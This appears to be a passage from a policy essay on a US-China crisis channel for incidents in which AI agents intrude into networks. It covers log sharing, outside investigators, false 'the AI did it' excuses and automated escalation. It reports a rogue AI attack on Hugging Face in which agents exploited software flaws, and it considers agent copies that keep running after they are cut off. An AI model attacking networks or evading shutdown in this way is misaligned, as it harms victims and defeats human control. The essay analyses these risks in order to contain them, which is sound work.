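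The American duty office could also send a hash of each log file in the first hour. If it later handed over the files, China could check that nobody had altered them since. This would not rule out earlier changes, but it would leave very little time to prepare a false record.

The list of addresses and stolen accounts is also useful evidence of intent. A government carrying out a deliberate attack would not want to hand it over, because the victim could use it to shut the attackers out. It might hand over only part of the list, so China should become more suspicious if its officers found compromised accounts or addresses missing from it. An honest American government could also miss some, so the message should describe the list as incomplete.

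### What secrecy rules out

The United States would be very reluctant to share complete transcripts. They could reveal how the company's models work and which software flaws the agents exploited, including some that American intelligence might be using. Chinese companies might also use the agents' written reasoning to train their own models. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of taking the output of American models for this purpose.

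OpenAI limited what even friendly investigators could publish. It let METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but publish only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI released its own findings the same day but still had not disclosed some matters. A Chinese request for the full record would be much less likely to succeed.

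China would also have secrets to protect, including the radar link and the methods its officers used to find the intruders. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could start by agreeing to always share a short list of details that reveal little about how a model works: times, addresses, affected accounts and the steps taken to stop the agents.

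For anything more, the two governments could use outside investigators, as Ukraine did when it invited nuclear inspectors in 2022. The investigators could read the transcripts at the company and report only whether they found an order. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require access to every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. China might not trust an American non-profit, so the two governments would have to choose the investigators before an incident, which seems a long way off.

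### When the sender doesn't know the truth

The first message might still be wrong, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how easily this could happen. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR published its report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

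As with India's stray missile in 2022, this is a reason to delay the explanation but not the first notice. China would urgently need to know whether the intrusion was part of an American attack, whether it had stopped and whether American forces were doing anything unusual. The duty office could answer the last question within minutes, and Chinese officers could check part of the answer themselves.

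The most dangerous mistake would probably be to announce too early that the agents had stopped. If a few copies were still running, the next intrusion would look like proof that the United States had lied. The United States should therefore say which access it has cut and ask the victim what activity it can still see. The two governments could be fairly confident that the incident was over only if they combined this information.

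The sender may have no useful logs. If someone downloaded a model and ran it on rented computers, the developer would have no record of what it did, and investigators would first have to find out who ran it. An intruder could also route an attack through American servers to make it look American. The notice should leave both possibilities open until investigators rule them out.

### "The AI did it"

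A government that had ordered an attack could blame an AI system, and this excuse would become more believable as real accidents became more common. Suppose a country discovers ten serious intrusions, of which a rival ordered nine and an AI system caused one by accident. The rival blames AI for the accident and for three of the attacks it ordered, so the explanation is true one time in four. If there were nine accidents as well as the nine ordered attacks, and the rival blamed AI for every accident and the same three attacks, the explanation would be true three times in four.

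Blaming an AI system for an incident might sometimes do good, because a victim that half-believed the excuse would have a way to avoid retaliating. Russia's denial may have helped contain the battle near Khasham in 2018 in much the same way. But a rival whose excuse was accepted could keep probing a warning network until it learned how to disable the network, which would make a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

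The best way to discourage a government from falsely blaming an AI system for an attack it ordered is to attach obligations to that excuse. The two countries could agree that each is responsible for damage done by AI systems operating from its territory, whether or not anyone ordered it. A government that blamed an AI system would then have to help repair the damage, hand over the access the system had gained and suspend similar tests until it had found the fault. An innocent government could do all of this, if reluctantly, while one that had ordered the attack would lose much of what it had gained.

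This would also discourage honest governments from reporting accidents. Negotiators could reduce the problem by asking less of a government that reported an incident before the victim complained, but a government that expected nobody to trace the intrusion would still be tempted to stay silent.

Sisson's rule on human authority would help here, even though it would not stop an AI agent from disobeying. If the United States had promised that only people could start an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command systems, it could no longer excuse such an attack by saying that an AI had started it, because it would be admitting that it had failed to keep control. China could reasonably ask what had gone wrong and what the United States was changing.

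Rivals may also doubt that a company acted alone. When the American agencies accused the Chinese firms, they said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Chinese officials could easily assume the same about an American AI company, particularly one that sold its models to the Pentagon. A government that expected to use this channel would have reason to keep military cyber operations visibly separate from commercial testing, with different staff and computers.

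### When software moves faster than people

Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before understanding what happened. The fastest of the leaders' hotline replies described earlier took 34 minutes, and two programs could exchange thousands of moves in that time.

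No call could keep up with that. But people still make the decisions that matter most for nuclear risk, such as whether to raise an alert or strike a missile base, and they may make them hours later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down the next day, which would have left time for many messages. A hotline is useful in a cyber incident mainly because it can influence how leaders respond afterwards.

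Governments would have to limit the automatic exchange beforehand. They could let defensive software block traffic, disconnect computers and restore damaged files, but require a person to approve any action that entered a foreign network. Military commanders may object that this gives a fast attacker an advantage, and neither side could inspect the other's software to see whether it followed the rule. A state would still benefit from adopting the rule alone, because its own software could not start a conflict by mistake.

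Nuclear officers would need instructions as well. NORAD was once prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, but AI intrusions would make such failures more common and therefore weaker evidence. In the example, the Chinese officers lost their radar data for 11 minutes. It came back at 18:51, 14 minutes before anyone at the American company noticed the intrusion and 49 minutes before the first message. During the outage, the officers would have had only their other sensors and their standing orders. Those orders should require them to treat the lost data as missing information rather than a sign of attack, check the remaining sensors and ask the United States what it knows.
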